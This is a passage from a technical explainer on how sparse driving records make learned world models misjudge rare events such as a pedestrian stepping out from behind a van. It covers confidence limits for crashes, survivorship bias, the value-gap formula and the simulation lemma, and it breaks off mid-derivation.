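# How errors in learned driving models distort performance estimates for rare situations

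## What a learned driving model predicts and how a planner is scored in it

Automated vehicles use planning software to choose their movements, and developers test each new version in simulation before putting it on the road. Many simulators now include neural networks, trained on recorded driving, that predict what happens next in traffic from what has just happened and what the vehicle under test does. Simulated tests are cheap and let developers stage dangerous situations whenever they want without injuring anyone. However, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) describes safety-critical interactions as sparse in driving logs and expensive to validate. A model trained on those logs therefore has the least data on the situations that matter most to a safety test.

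### One scene and its vocabulary

Suppose a car is driving down a residential street at 17 mph when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van parked at the kerb ahead. The *ego vehicle* is the car whose driving the developers want to test. The *state* is everything about the scene at one moment that affects what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, the size of the van and the grip of the road. An *action* is what the ego vehicle does over the next fraction of a second, such as braking hard. The *policy*, or planner, is the rule for choosing the action from what the vehicle observes.

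In this scene, the observation differs from the state because the pedestrian is part of the state but appears in no camera image until she clears the van. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction in its formulation of driving, with a true world state that nobody observes and observations that depend on it. Even when everyone is in plain view, the ego vehicle cannot sense other people's intentions and must infer them from motion and context (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*).

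A *transition model* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. For the van scene it might assign 60% to the pedestrian walking on while the car brakes, 30% to her freezing and 10% to her stepping back. With a small number of possible states, learning such a model amounts to counting. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the estimate as

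$$\hat M(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{C[s,a,s']}{\sum_{s''}C[s,a,s'']}$$

where $C[s,a,s']$ is the number of times the records show action $a$ in state $s$ leading to state $s'$. If the records never show that action in that state, the formula has nothing to divide, and the survey's default gives every state the same probability. Real traffic has far too many states for a table, so developers fit a neural network, which fills the gaps by generalising from other situations. The term *world model* means a learned transition model, and in driving it usually refers to one that generates future camera images.

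Two more pieces complete the test. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, say −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, though developers normally add terms for progress and comfort. A *rollout* is one run of the scene: the policy picks an action, the transition model draws a next state, and the cycle repeats until the scene ends. The *value* of policy $\pi$ under model $M$ is the total reward it earns on average:

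$$V^{\pi}_{M}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At ten steps per second and $\gamma=0.99$, a collision three seconds into the scene counts about 74% as much as an immediate one.

Nobody can compute this expectation exactly for real traffic, so developers estimate it by running $N$ rollouts and averaging their discounted totals:

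$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r\!\left(s_t^{(i)},a_t^{(i)}\right)$$

Suppose the planner hits the pedestrian in one of every thousand simulated rollouts, ignoring discounting. Ten thousand rollouts will then contain about ten collisions, and the standard error of the estimated rate, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, is roughly a third of the rate. A million rollouts reduce that to about 3%. But the average converges on the collision rate *in the model*. If the model makes the pedestrian too likely to stop at the edge of the van, the estimate will still be wrong after a million rollouts, despite its small standard error.

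Practical benchmarks often score a whole rollout at once instead of summing a reward step by step. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes one example, nuPlan, a public dataset and simulator. In its closed-loop tests, a scenario's score is a weighted average of several measures, multiplied by pass-or-fail scores for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, making progress and driving in the right direction. The collision and direction scores also allow half marks. In the weighted average, time to collision and progress along the route each have a weight of 5, the speed limit 4 and comfort 2. An at-fault collision can therefore reduce a scenario's score to zero however smooth the ride was. But the final score is the plain average over all scenarios, so one zero among a thousand otherwise perfect runs lowers it by 0.001.

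### The three things a simulator may learn

To run the van scene, a simulator needs three separate predictions, and its developers can write each by hand or learn it from data.

One is the ego vehicle's own motion, such as how many metres the car needs to stop once the planner asks for full braking. nuPlan computes this motion with a hand-written *kinematic bicycle model*, which reduces the car to a front and a rear wheel on a rigid frame and ignores forces. *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins for Testing Automated Driving Controllers* (2025) reports that a kinematic model cannot precisely reproduce a physical vehicle, and replaces it with a recurrent neural network that predicts the vehicle's speed. The difference can change what a planner has to do. In the parking simulator of *Physics-Informed Neural State-Space Modeling of Battery-Electric Vehicle Dynamics*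 (2026), the planner still uses a bicycle model, as it would in a real car, but a learned model determines how the car moves. At low speed, motor torque makes the simulated car creep forward even against a fixed gentle brake, so the developers had to add a function that holds the brake down.

The model also predicts how other road users behave, which in this scene means whether the pedestrian walks on, freezes or runs. Finally, it predicts what the cameras, and the lidar that measures distance with laser light, would register from the car's new position. Simulated images are necessary for an *end-to-end* policy, which plans a path directly from camera images, but not for a planner that takes in a list of object positions.

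AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source research simulator, runs the policy, physics, traffic and camera images in separate programs. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a video model that generates the camera images. Before each stretch of video, the simulator sends the model a simple drawing of the scene, with lane lines and a box for every road user, and the model turns it into photorealistic frames. The boxes follow paths from a recording or a traffic model. A pedestrian can therefore look convincing but walk in a way no real pedestrian would, and a test of image quality will not detect this. The car's own motion can also be computed outside the image model. *ZYT-World* (2026) takes changes in the car's position and heading as input, so another component must first convert steering and braking commands into movement.

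### Kinds of driving simulator

In an *open-loop* test, the planner's output has no effect on what it observes next. nuPlan's open-loop score, for example, measures how closely the planned path matches the one a human driver took. In a *closed-loop* test, the planner's actions change what it observes next, so braking half a second late leaves the car closer to a pedestrian at the next step. The main kinds of closed-loop simulator differ in where the other road users and the images come from.

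**Log replay** moves every other road user along its recorded path, whatever the ego vehicle does. If the tested planner reaches the van a second earlier than the recorded driver did, the pedestrian behind it still walks the recorded line, even into the side of the car. Montali and colleagues note that replay heavily overstates how aggressive people are, since a replayed driver never gives way. Hand-written rules such as the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula, have the opposite fault and make simulated drivers too accommodating. nuPlan offers both options for vehicles, but pedestrians and cyclists follow their recordings even in its "reactive" mode, because Karnchanachari and colleagues consider their behaviour often uncooperative and hard to model.

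**Learned traffic agents** are networks trained on recorded traffic to generate the movements of other road users. In Montali and colleagues' challenge for such models, an entry receives 1.1 seconds of history and must simulate up to 128 road users for the next eight seconds, updating the scene ten times a second. Because the same situation can unfold in several ways, the score depends on how probable the recorded continuation is under the entry's simulated futures.

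**Video-generating world models** produce the sensor data itself. They compete with simulators that reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and render it from new positions, which works well only near the recording car's path. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) says that its Waymo World Model stays realistic on routes that differ greatly from the recorded one. The model generates both camera and lidar data, and engineers control it through driving actions, scene layout or written instructions. It builds on Genie 3, a general video-trained model from Google DeepMind, which Waymo says lets it simulate situations its fleet never encountered. The announcement includes demonstration clips of such situations, including a tornado and an elephant, but gives no measurements of how accurately the scenes unfold.

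Developers already connect such models to complete driving systems. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a model whose generated views feed Xiaomi's driving software in closed-loop tests. The tests in *X-World 1.6* (2026) start with real recordings from before the event of interest, so that the policy has time to perceive and respond, and then switch to generated images.

Video generation also creates a timing problem. OmniDreams generates frames in blocks of 8 for one camera or 16 for four cameras, and in AlpaSim the ego vehicle commits to its path until the next block begins. At the training video's 30 frames per second, 16 frames last just over half a second, and a car at 17 mph travels about four metres in that time. That distance may be the difference between a near miss and a collision in the van scene.

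### Scoring a planner that was not driving

The people in the recordings were not using the planner under test, so scoring it from those recordings requires *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy collected. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) treats this problem as a form of counterfactual reasoning. Model-based evaluation fits a transition model to the recordings and runs the new planner inside it. Reweighting keeps the recorded trips unchanged and gives more weight to those that the new planner would have been more likely to produce.

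Most simulation of the kind described here is model-based. This is appealing because, as Luo and colleagues observe, a learned model is separate from the policy that gathered its data, so developers can use it to evaluate other policies. But the procedure does not restrict developers to policies that resemble the recorded drivers.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, whereas a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from a model of human drivers, so the size of the claimed benefit depends on how well that model describes what a person would have done.

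### Three ways to be rare

A *rare state* is a situation that seldom occurs, such as a broken-down truck facing the wrong way across the road. Some states are missing from a dataset because its makers left them out. For example, nuPlan has no night driving or heavy rain, because these would have degraded the automatic labelling of road users.

A *rare action in a common state* is harder to notice. Recordings may contain thousands of quiet streets with a van at the kerb, and in nearly all of them the driver carries on. If a planner brakes to a standstill there or swerves into the oncoming lane, the model has to predict the outcome from almost no relevant recordings, even though every camera image up to that moment looks ordinary. Data collection makes recordings of such actions even rarer. For example, nuPlan's drivers were told to drive naturally and safely.

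The Santa Monica crash is closer to a rare combination of common elements. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes dry weather, daylight, a queue of five vehicles at a stop sign, and a child who left the last of them and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. Each element is common near a school in the morning. If five elements each appeared independently in one scene out of twenty, all five would coincide in one scene out of 3.2 million. In practice, school mornings bring children and queues together, so the combination would be more common than that, but only recordings of the elements together can establish by how much. The list of elements can also be uncertain. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), from the opening of the US road safety regulator's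 own investigation, describes the child running from behind a double-parked SUV and does not mention a queue at a stop sign.

OmniDreams' developers search their archive for conditions that ordinary driving under-represents, such as rare weather, construction zones and complex interactions, and give those clips more weight in training. This works for anything a person thinks to search for, but there are too many combinations of common elements to handle the same way. Twenty elements allow 15,504 different sets of five.

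### Ignorance and randomness

A prediction about the pedestrian can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is that people in what looks like the same position sometimes walk on and sometimes freeze. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness that remains however much data researchers collect. A model that predicts a single next state cannot represent it, so Luo and colleagues use models that output a probability distribution. The second reason is that the developers have seen too few people in her position to know whether the chance that she walks on is 60% or 90%. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, and more recordings would reduce it.

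The boundary between chance and what the model could learn depends partly on what the state includes. If the model receives only a pedestrian's position and speed, whether she has noticed the car appears random. Adding the direction of her gaze could let the model learn some of what had appeared random.

Rollouts from a single model show only the randomness in its predictions. If the model gives a pedestrian a 60% chance of walking on, she will do so in about 60% of the rollouts, whether that estimate came from ten thousand recorded pedestrians or three.

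## Why sparse records give wrong transition probabilities

A transition probability learned from recorded driving can be wrong for three reasons. The recordings may contain too few examples of the situation. They may lack dangerous outcomes because drivers prevented them or nobody kept the footage. They may also contain no driver who took the action that the tested planner takes. More recordings of the same kind add examples of the situation, but they don't supply the missing outcomes or actions.

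### Too few visits

Suppose the pedestrian who steps out from behind the van really keeps walking 60% of the time. An estimate of this probability from $n$ recorded pedestrians in her position has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, the same as an estimate of a rate from $n$ rollouts, so halving the error takes four times as many recordings. The error is about 28 percentage points with three pedestrians, about 5 with a hundred, and about half a point with ten thousand.

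The rarer a situation is, the more driving it takes to record a given number of visits to it. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Bai and Wang, 2020) analyses evaluation with a model that estimates transition probabilities by counting recorded transitions. Suppose $d_m$ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the recorded policy reaches any state and action. Other things equal, the number of recorded runs that guarantees an evaluation error below $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/(d_m\epsilon^2)$. If the rarest situation becomes a thousand times rarer, the same guarantee takes about a thousand times as many runs.

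Counting is especially misleading when the outcome of interest has never occurred. Suppose the recordings contain 30 conflicts of one kind, in which a car and a pedestrian were on course to collide, and all 30 ended safely. The estimated crash probability is zero. But if the true probability is $p$, 30 conflicts in a row will end safely with probability $(1-p)^{30}$, and setting this to 5% gives

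$$p = 1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 0.095$$

If 30 recorded conflicts include no crash, the probability of a crash in a conflict could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. With 300 conflicts and no crash, this upper limit falls to about 1%. The limit is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ conflicts without a crash, so it would take about 30,000 of them to rule out a probability above one in 10,000. These figures assume that the conflicts are independent and equally dangerous. If a few drivers recorded most of them on the same streets, that assumption is doubtful and the limits may be too low.

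When the records contain no visits to a state and action, there is no data to estimate the transition probabilities from, so they are set by convention. Luo and colleagues make them equal, while Yin and colleagues set them all to zero. If the table has three possible next states and one is a crash, the first convention gives a crash probability of one third and the second gives zero.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, a position paper on crash prediction, derive a limit for the case where some crashes have occurred. They treat each time step as a crash with small probability $p$ or no crash otherwise. Over $N$ independent steps, no unbiased estimator of $p$ can have a relative standard error much below

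$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

Since $Np$ is the expected number of crashes, precision depends on how many crashes the recordings contain, regardless of their length. A hundred crashes give a relative error of 10%, and four give 50%. Li and colleagues put $p$ between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-6}$ per step. At the lower end, recording a hundred crashes would take 100 billion steps, or about 2.8 million hours at ten steps a second.

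Even a very large fleet records few unusual scenes. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for rare and difficult situations. An automated search selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. The public dataset has 4,021 clips in 11 categories, including construction zones, cyclists, and animals or furniture on the road. That averages about 366 clips per category, and the pedestrian category covers many scenes besides a child emerging from behind a van. Most clips show something unusual but no real conflict, so there are even fewer real conflicts of any one kind.

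### Outcomes missing for a reason

The sample-size formulas assume that the recordings are a fair sample of what happens. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) argues that in driving data they are not, because the drivers and safety operators who make the recordings resolve most conflicts before impact. When a dangerous interaction does appear in a log, it almost always ends safely. A model trained on such logs learns what follows danger only from the cases that turned out well, which is the *survivorship bias* of the title. (When the researchers gave existing models footage from just before real crashes, the models often generated a safe ending.)

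Suppose that 5% of a certain kind of conflict end in a crash, but that a crash is only a tenth as likely as a safe ending to reach the training set. The crash rate in the training set is then

$$\frac{0.05\times 0.1}{0.05\times 0.1+0.95}\approx 0.005$$

or about 0.5%. More recordings will narrow the confidence interval around 0.5% and leave the true value far outside it. Milder versions of this affect official data too. Li and colleagues report that police records miss 30–40% of minor or non-injury crashes.

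The bias can arise even if developers keep every recording. For example, 70% of pedestrians at a kerb might see the approaching car and wait, while the other 30% don't see it and walk into the road. Human drivers watch the pedestrian's face and carry on only if she has seen them. Every recording of a driver carrying on therefore shows a pedestrian who waited, and a model that receives positions and speeds but not faces learns that pedestrians wait when cars carry on. A planner that always carries on will have a pedestrian walk into its path in 30% of cases. This is an example of *confounding*, in which something missing from the model's inputs, here the pedestrian's gaze, influences both the recorded action and the outcome.

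Li and colleagues propose learning from near misses as well as crashes, since near misses are far more common. They would add to the crash data scenes that ended safely but had an estimated crash probability above some threshold. If such scenes occur with probability $\alpha$ per step, the relative error falls to about $1/\sqrt{N(p+\alpha)}$, but this is the error in the combined rate of crashes and near misses. With four crashes and a thousand near misses, the combined rate is known to about 3%, while the crash rate is still uncertain by 50%. Calculating the crash rate from the combined rate requires the share of dangerous scenes that end in a crash, and only the four crashes give direct evidence of that share.

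That share is hard to establish by other means. Engineers often measure danger by *time to collision*, the time until impact if nobody changes speed or direction. Li and colleagues observe that many conflicts below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that there is no agreement on what counts as dangerous between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for extrapolating beyond the observed range, can estimate crashes from the distribution of near misses, but it relies on assumptions about the shape of the distribution's tail that are hard to check.

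### Actions nobody took

Data on an action can also be missing altogether. If the recordings contain $N$ steps, the expected number that show action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$N\,d(s)\,\mu(a\mid s)$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of steps spent in that state and $\mu(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the recorded drivers took that action there. If every driver braked for the pedestrian, then $\mu(\text{carry on}\mid s)=0$ and the count is zero for any $N$. Ten million recordings of braking do not show how she would have responded to a car that kept coming. Yin and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the recorded policy has some chance of reaching every state that any policy could reach. Human drivers try hard to violate that assumption.

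In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap for a video-generating world model. They found that Vista, an earlier model trained on ordinary driving logs, could fail to follow a command to steer off the road. They added 88,000 clips from the driving simulator CARLA to about four million clips of web driving video and 85,000 from a research dataset. In some of the CARLA clips, a program chose the steering angle and speed at random from preset lists, which produced mistakes that no test driver would make on purpose.

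The extra simulator data improved the model's ability to follow ordinary commands. On 540 samples from Waymo recordings, the researchers compared the requested path with the path that the generated video appeared to show. The difference was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim without simulator data and 0.86 with it; real video scored 0.58, which reflects measurement error. For dangerous commands, viewers preferred ReSim's videos both for realism and for following the path. This is weaker evidence about the transition probabilities, because viewers could judge whether the car left the road as instructed but had no recording of what would really have happened next. ReSim also learned the consequences of reckless driving from CARLA, so any errors in how CARLA simulates them could pass into ReSim.

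Planners trained by imitation have a similar gap. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) reports an experiment on ReCogDrive, a driving model that first imitates human drivers and then improves by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model proposes a group of paths for each scene, and training reinforces those that score better than the rest. The researchers inserted hazards into 300 scenes and had the imitation-trained model propose 32 paths for each. In 73.7% of the groups, all the paths scored the same, which left nothing to learn from, and only 1.3% would have reinforced a safe path. If developers recorded new data while such a planner drove, the data would therefore contain few examples of successful emergency braking.

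### An error that barely changes the training loss

Developers train a transition model by adjusting its parameters to reduce a *loss*, an error score averaged over all recorded steps. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Suppose a pedestrian emerges from behind a van on one step in 100,000 and walks on half the time, but the model gives walking on a probability of only 0.1%. The model's expected loss on those steps is about 3.45, compared with 0.69 for a model with the right probability. Averaged over all steps, this error adds only 0.000028 to the loss. An equally small improvement in predicting how cars follow each other on a motorway would cancel it out. Checking the model on recordings held back from training does not help much, because they contain the same mix of steps.

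In video models, an error on a rare event counts for even less during training. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* points out that the usual loss weights every part of the image equally, so the background dominates. If the pedestrian fills 1% of the image on one step in 100,000, she accounts for one ten-millionth of the loss terms. The paper therefore gives extra weight to the regions that contain road users. Yang and colleagues found a related shortcut in a model that learns by removing noise added to video. When the noise is slight, the model can restore a frame by averaging the neighbouring frames, without learning how anything moves. They therefore raised the share of heavily noised training examples from a half to two thirds.

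Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, analyse how rarity affects learning. A network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters, each following the *gradient*, the direction that improves the average score fastest. Developers estimate the gradient from a random batch of data. If one step in a million is critical to safety, a batch of 1,000 steps contains no critical step 99.9% of the time.

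Liu and Feng assume that the ordinary steps contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Leaving them out then keeps the expected gradient the same and removes the noise they add. If squared gradients are also about as large on critical steps as on ordinary ones, the usual estimate has at least $10^r$ times the variance of the estimate from critical steps alone, where

$$r=-\log_{10}P(\text{critical})$$

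For one step in a million, $r$ is 6, and matching the precision of the cleaner estimate would take about a million times as much data.

A factor of a million is probably too high for a transition model. Early in training, ordinary steps contribute to the gradient because the network has not yet learned how traffic normally moves. Their average contribution later approaches zero, but by then the gradients on critical steps are likely to be larger than the others, since the model's predictions are least accurate there. If they were ten times as large, the factor would fall to about 10,000. Liu and Feng say that neither condition has to hold exactly, and a factor of 10,000 would still be a serious obstacle.

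Their argument also implies that as an automated vehicle becomes safer, it meets fewer dangerous situations, and its developers can learn less from its logs. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) makes the same point.

Training on the rare cases more often may not fix these errors. According to Liu and Feng, object recognition methods for unbalanced data usually cope with ratios below 1,000 to 1, while safety-critical driving tasks often exceed a million to 1. Repeating every recording of the van scene leaves the proportions of its endings unchanged, and repeating only the crashes distorts them. If 1% of conflicts end in a crash and developers use each crash 50 times, the network learns a crash rate of about 34%. In an earlier version of the argument, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) therefore warn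 against training on crashes alone and call for including near misses that the vehicle survived.

Where data are missing, the network generalises from situations it treats as similar. For a car that does not brake at the van, the closest recordings may show cars passing parked vans with nobody nearby, or pedestrians waiting at the kerb. The network may therefore predict that this pedestrian will stop. Two networks could fit the recordings equally well, yet one could give her a 1% chance of walking into the car and the other a 40% chance. The training loss would be no basis for choosing between them.

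### What physics and general knowledge can supply

Sparse records may not always prevent accurate predictions. Predicting that a car travelling at 17 mph cannot stop within a metre, for example, does not require records of a thousand crashes. Liu and Feng suggest that because people learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training, a system that generalises and reasons well enough might not need extensive data on rare events either.

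For the motion of the vehicle, the objection is largely right. Ignoring reaction time, the distance a car needs to stop is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $\mu$ here stands for the grip between tyre and road. At 17 mph, the distance is about 4 metres with a grip of 0.7, typical of a dry road, and about 10 metres with a grip of 0.3. Engineers can measure grip in hard stops on an empty track and apply the result to a street where nobody has ever braked hard. Physics also rules out impossible events, such as one car passing through another.

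Li and colleagues criticise simulators for varying physical conditions independently, which gives unrealistic frequencies for dangerous combinations such as a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility. A simulator might calculate the outcome of each combination correctly and still produce the wrong crash rate.

Physics helps much less with human reactions. It limits how far a pedestrian can move in half a second, but walking on, freezing and stepping back may all fall within that limit. Drivers vary as much. Li and colleagues note that when an obstacle suddenly appears, some brake hard, while others swerve or do nothing. General knowledge is enough to list these reactions, but a safety estimate needs their probabilities. If the true probability of a dangerous reaction is one in a million and the model's estimate is two in a million, the absolute error is tiny, but the reaction will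 occur twice as often in simulation as in reality.

Behavioural theory is one possible source of those probabilities. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) starts from bounded rationality, the idea that people choose sensibly but with limited information and time to think. It fits a model based on this idea to a large set of ordinary driving data and uses the model to estimate the probability of rare events. This method can need far fewer crashes than the $1/\sqrt{Np}$ limit would require, because the limit applies only to unbiased estimators. But the estimate depends on the theory holding in emergencies, where few observations exist to test it.

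Crash records and synthetic scenes also have weaknesses. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* combines ordinary driving with a limited set of human crashes. Crash records can show how people behave in the last seconds before a crash, but they leave out similar conflicts that ended safely, so they cannot show how likely a crash was. Generated scenes avoid the shortage of recordings, but Zeng and Dong warn that a generator steered towards danger may produce physically or behaviourally implausible scenes. Liu and Feng see promise in large language and vision-language models as a source of general knowledge, but caution that these models sometimes make things up.

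New measurements would be better than any of these substitutes, but they are much easier to obtain for cars than for people. Developers can make hundreds of hard stops on a wet test track, but they cannot safely measure how often unsuspecting pedestrians freeze in front of an approaching car. The pedestrian dummies they use instead do not react to the car.

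## How a transition error becomes an error in the value estimate

The effect of a wrong transition probability on the value estimate depends on the planner as well as on the size of the error. A learned model that is badly wrong about how pedestrians respond to a car that keeps coming can still give the right score to a planner that always brakes, but it could make a planner that rarely brakes look safe. An exact formula relates the error in the value estimate to the transition error and the planner.

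### The value gap, step by step

Let $M(s'\mid s,a)$ be the real probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and let $\hat M(s'\mid s,a)$ be the learned model's estimate of it. The value of a planner $\pi$ from state $s$ is the reward it earns now plus the discounted value of wherever it ends up next:

$$V^{\pi}_{M}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}M(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}_{M}(s')\Big]$$

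The same equation holds inside the simulator, with $\hat M$ in place of $M$. Both use the same rewards, so subtracting one equation from the other removes them. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, then add and subtract the term $\sum_{s'}M(s'\mid s,a)V^{\pi}_{\hat M}(s')$. This splits the gap $\Delta(s)=V^{\pi}_{M}(s)-V^{\pi}_{\hat M}(s)$ into two parts:

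$$\Delta(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{s'}M(s'\mid s,a)\,\Delta(s')+\sum_{s'}\big(M(s'\mid s,a)-\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\big)V^{\pi}_{\hat M}(s')\Big]$$

The second sum is the error that the model introduces at this step, and the first carries forward whatever gap exists at the next state. Applying the equation again at the next state, and at every state after that, replaces the carried-forward gaps with a running total of single-step errors:

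$$V^{\pi}_{M}-V^{\pi}_{\hat M}=\gamma\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big(M(s'\mid s,a)-\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\big)V^{\pi}_{\hat M}(s')$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the *occupancy*, the expected number of times the planner takes action $a$ in state $s$ on the real road, with later visits discounted.

The formula multiplies how often the planner gets into a situation, how wrong the model is about what follows, and how much the possible outcomes differ in value. Only differences in value count, because both sets of probabilities add up to one and the errors for any state and action therefore add up to zero. If a conflict can end only in a crash or safely, with a real crash probability $p$ and a modelled one $\hat p$, the inner sum is

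$$(p-\hat p)\,\big(V(\text{crash})-V(\text{safe})\big)$$

Exchanging the roles of $M$ and $\hat M$ gives a second exact version, with occupancy from the simulator and values from the real world. This version is useful when the simulator never produces a certain conflict. The conflict then has zero simulated occupancy, so the whole gap comes from an earlier step, where the model assigned zero probability to the pedestrian stepping out from behind the van. Correcting how the simulated pedestrian reacts to the car would not make the value estimate more accurate, because she never appears.

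Developers cannot use either version to calculate the gap for a real street, because both contain the real probabilities the developers are trying to learn. The formula still helps them work out which errors matter.

### An invented example in which the ranking reverses

Suppose a trip lasts 100 steps, one trip in 1,000 contains a conflict with a pedestrian, and a crash subtracts 1,000 points. An assertive planner gains 0.1 points on every trip by saving time, even if it crashes, but it crashes in 20% of conflicts. A cautious planner gains nothing and crashes in 1% of conflicts. The learned model is right about the cautious planner but predicts that the assertive one crashes in only 2% of conflicts, perhaps because the recorded drivers nearly always braked. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores discounting.

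| Planner | Real crash probability in a conflict | Modelled crash probability | Real value per trip | Modelled value per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 20% | 2% | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| Cautious | 1% | 1% | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The assertive planner's real value is $0.1-0.001\times0.2\times1000=-0.1$, but its modelled value is $0.1-0.001\times0.02\times1000=+0.08$. The formula gives the same gap directly, as $0.001\times(0.20-0.02)\times(-1000)=-0.18$. The assertive planner therefore looks clearly better in simulation, although it is ten times worse on the road.

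This error would have little effect on an average measure of accuracy. *Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each outcome. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In a conflict, the distance between the real and modelled outcomes of the assertive planner's action is 0.18. But conflicts occur at only one step in 100,000, so if the model is perfect everywhere else, its average error along the assertive planner's trips is about 0.0000018 per step.

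With a million simulated trips for each planner, the wrong planner would score 0.09 higher, a difference of about 16 standard errors. The ranking would be right only if the assertive planner's modelled crash probability were above 11%, the point at which its modelled value falls to −0.01.

The direction of the error matters too. If the model gave the assertive planner a crash probability of 50%, it would be wrong by 30 percentage points instead of 18, and the value estimate would be further from the truth, but the cautious planner would still correctly rank higher.

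A model that underestimates every planner's crash probability by the same factor can also reverse the ranking. Suppose it divides all crash probabilities by ten, giving 2% and 0.1%. If the score counted only crashes, the cautious planner would still win. Once the score includes the 0.1-point gain for saving time, the assertive planner wins again, because the model has shrunk the expected crash penalty but not that gain. Developers who combine safety and progress in one score therefore need roughly correct crash probabilities, even if they only want a ranking.

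### Errors that do no harm

By the same formula, a large error can leave the value unchanged. The pedestrian behind the van has a 30% chance of freezing and a 10% chance of stepping back while the car brakes. If the model swaps these two probabilities, the total variation distance is 0.2, slightly more than in the assertive planner's conflicts. But if the car passes safely either way, at the same speed and with the same reward, the swap doesn't affect the value.

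Dann and colleagues give the example of a room with a television showing static in the background. A model that leaves out the static predicts the scene poorly, but it still gives the right value for any policy whose actions and rewards the static doesn't affect. Rustling leaves might be the equivalent in driving. Predicting them badly doesn't affect the value estimate for a planner that takes in a list of object positions, but it may for an end-to-end policy, because any change in the image could change when the policy brakes.

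This is a valid objection to judging driving models by overall prediction error, which can make a good simulator look bad as easily as it can make a bad one look good. But in a safety test, developers need to know which outcomes are equivalent before they can ignore an error. This is easy to judge for swaying leaves, but a pedestrian's half-step towards the kerb may determine whether she is in the car's path a second later.

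### What a limit on the largest error guarantees

If developers can show that the model is never wrong by more than a certain amount, they can put a limit on the value gap. Luo and colleagues credit the first such result, the *simulation lemma*, to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, who published it in 2002. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the modelled rewards are never wrong by more than $\epsilon_R$. Suppose also that in every state the real and modelled next-state probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon_T$ in $L_1$ distance, which is twice the total variation distance. Then for any policy,

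$$\big|V^{\pi}_{M}-V^{\pi}_{\hat M}\big|\le\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$1/(1-\gamma)$ is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter to the score. A discount factor of 0.99 gives 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten steps a second. The effective horizon is squared in the transition term but not in the reward term, so an error in predicting what happens next can distort the estimated score far more than an equally large error in the reward.

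With $\gamma=0.99$, no reward error and $\epsilon_T=0.02$, the limit on the error in the value estimate is 99. The largest possible value is 100, so the guarantee rules out almost no errors, even though the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual proof of the lemma counts some of the error more than once. If a model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states at each step, the proof adds a further 1% every step without excluding the probability that was already wrong. After 200 steps, the total would be 200%, which is impossible.

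To see the correction, imagine running the real world and the simulator side by side, matching each pair of runs for as long as possible. At each step, at most 1% of the pairs that still match will separate, and a pair that has already separated cannot separate again. After $t$ steps, at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$ of the pairs still match. In this case that is about 37% after 100 steps and 13% after 200. Adding up the largest possible loss on the rest gives

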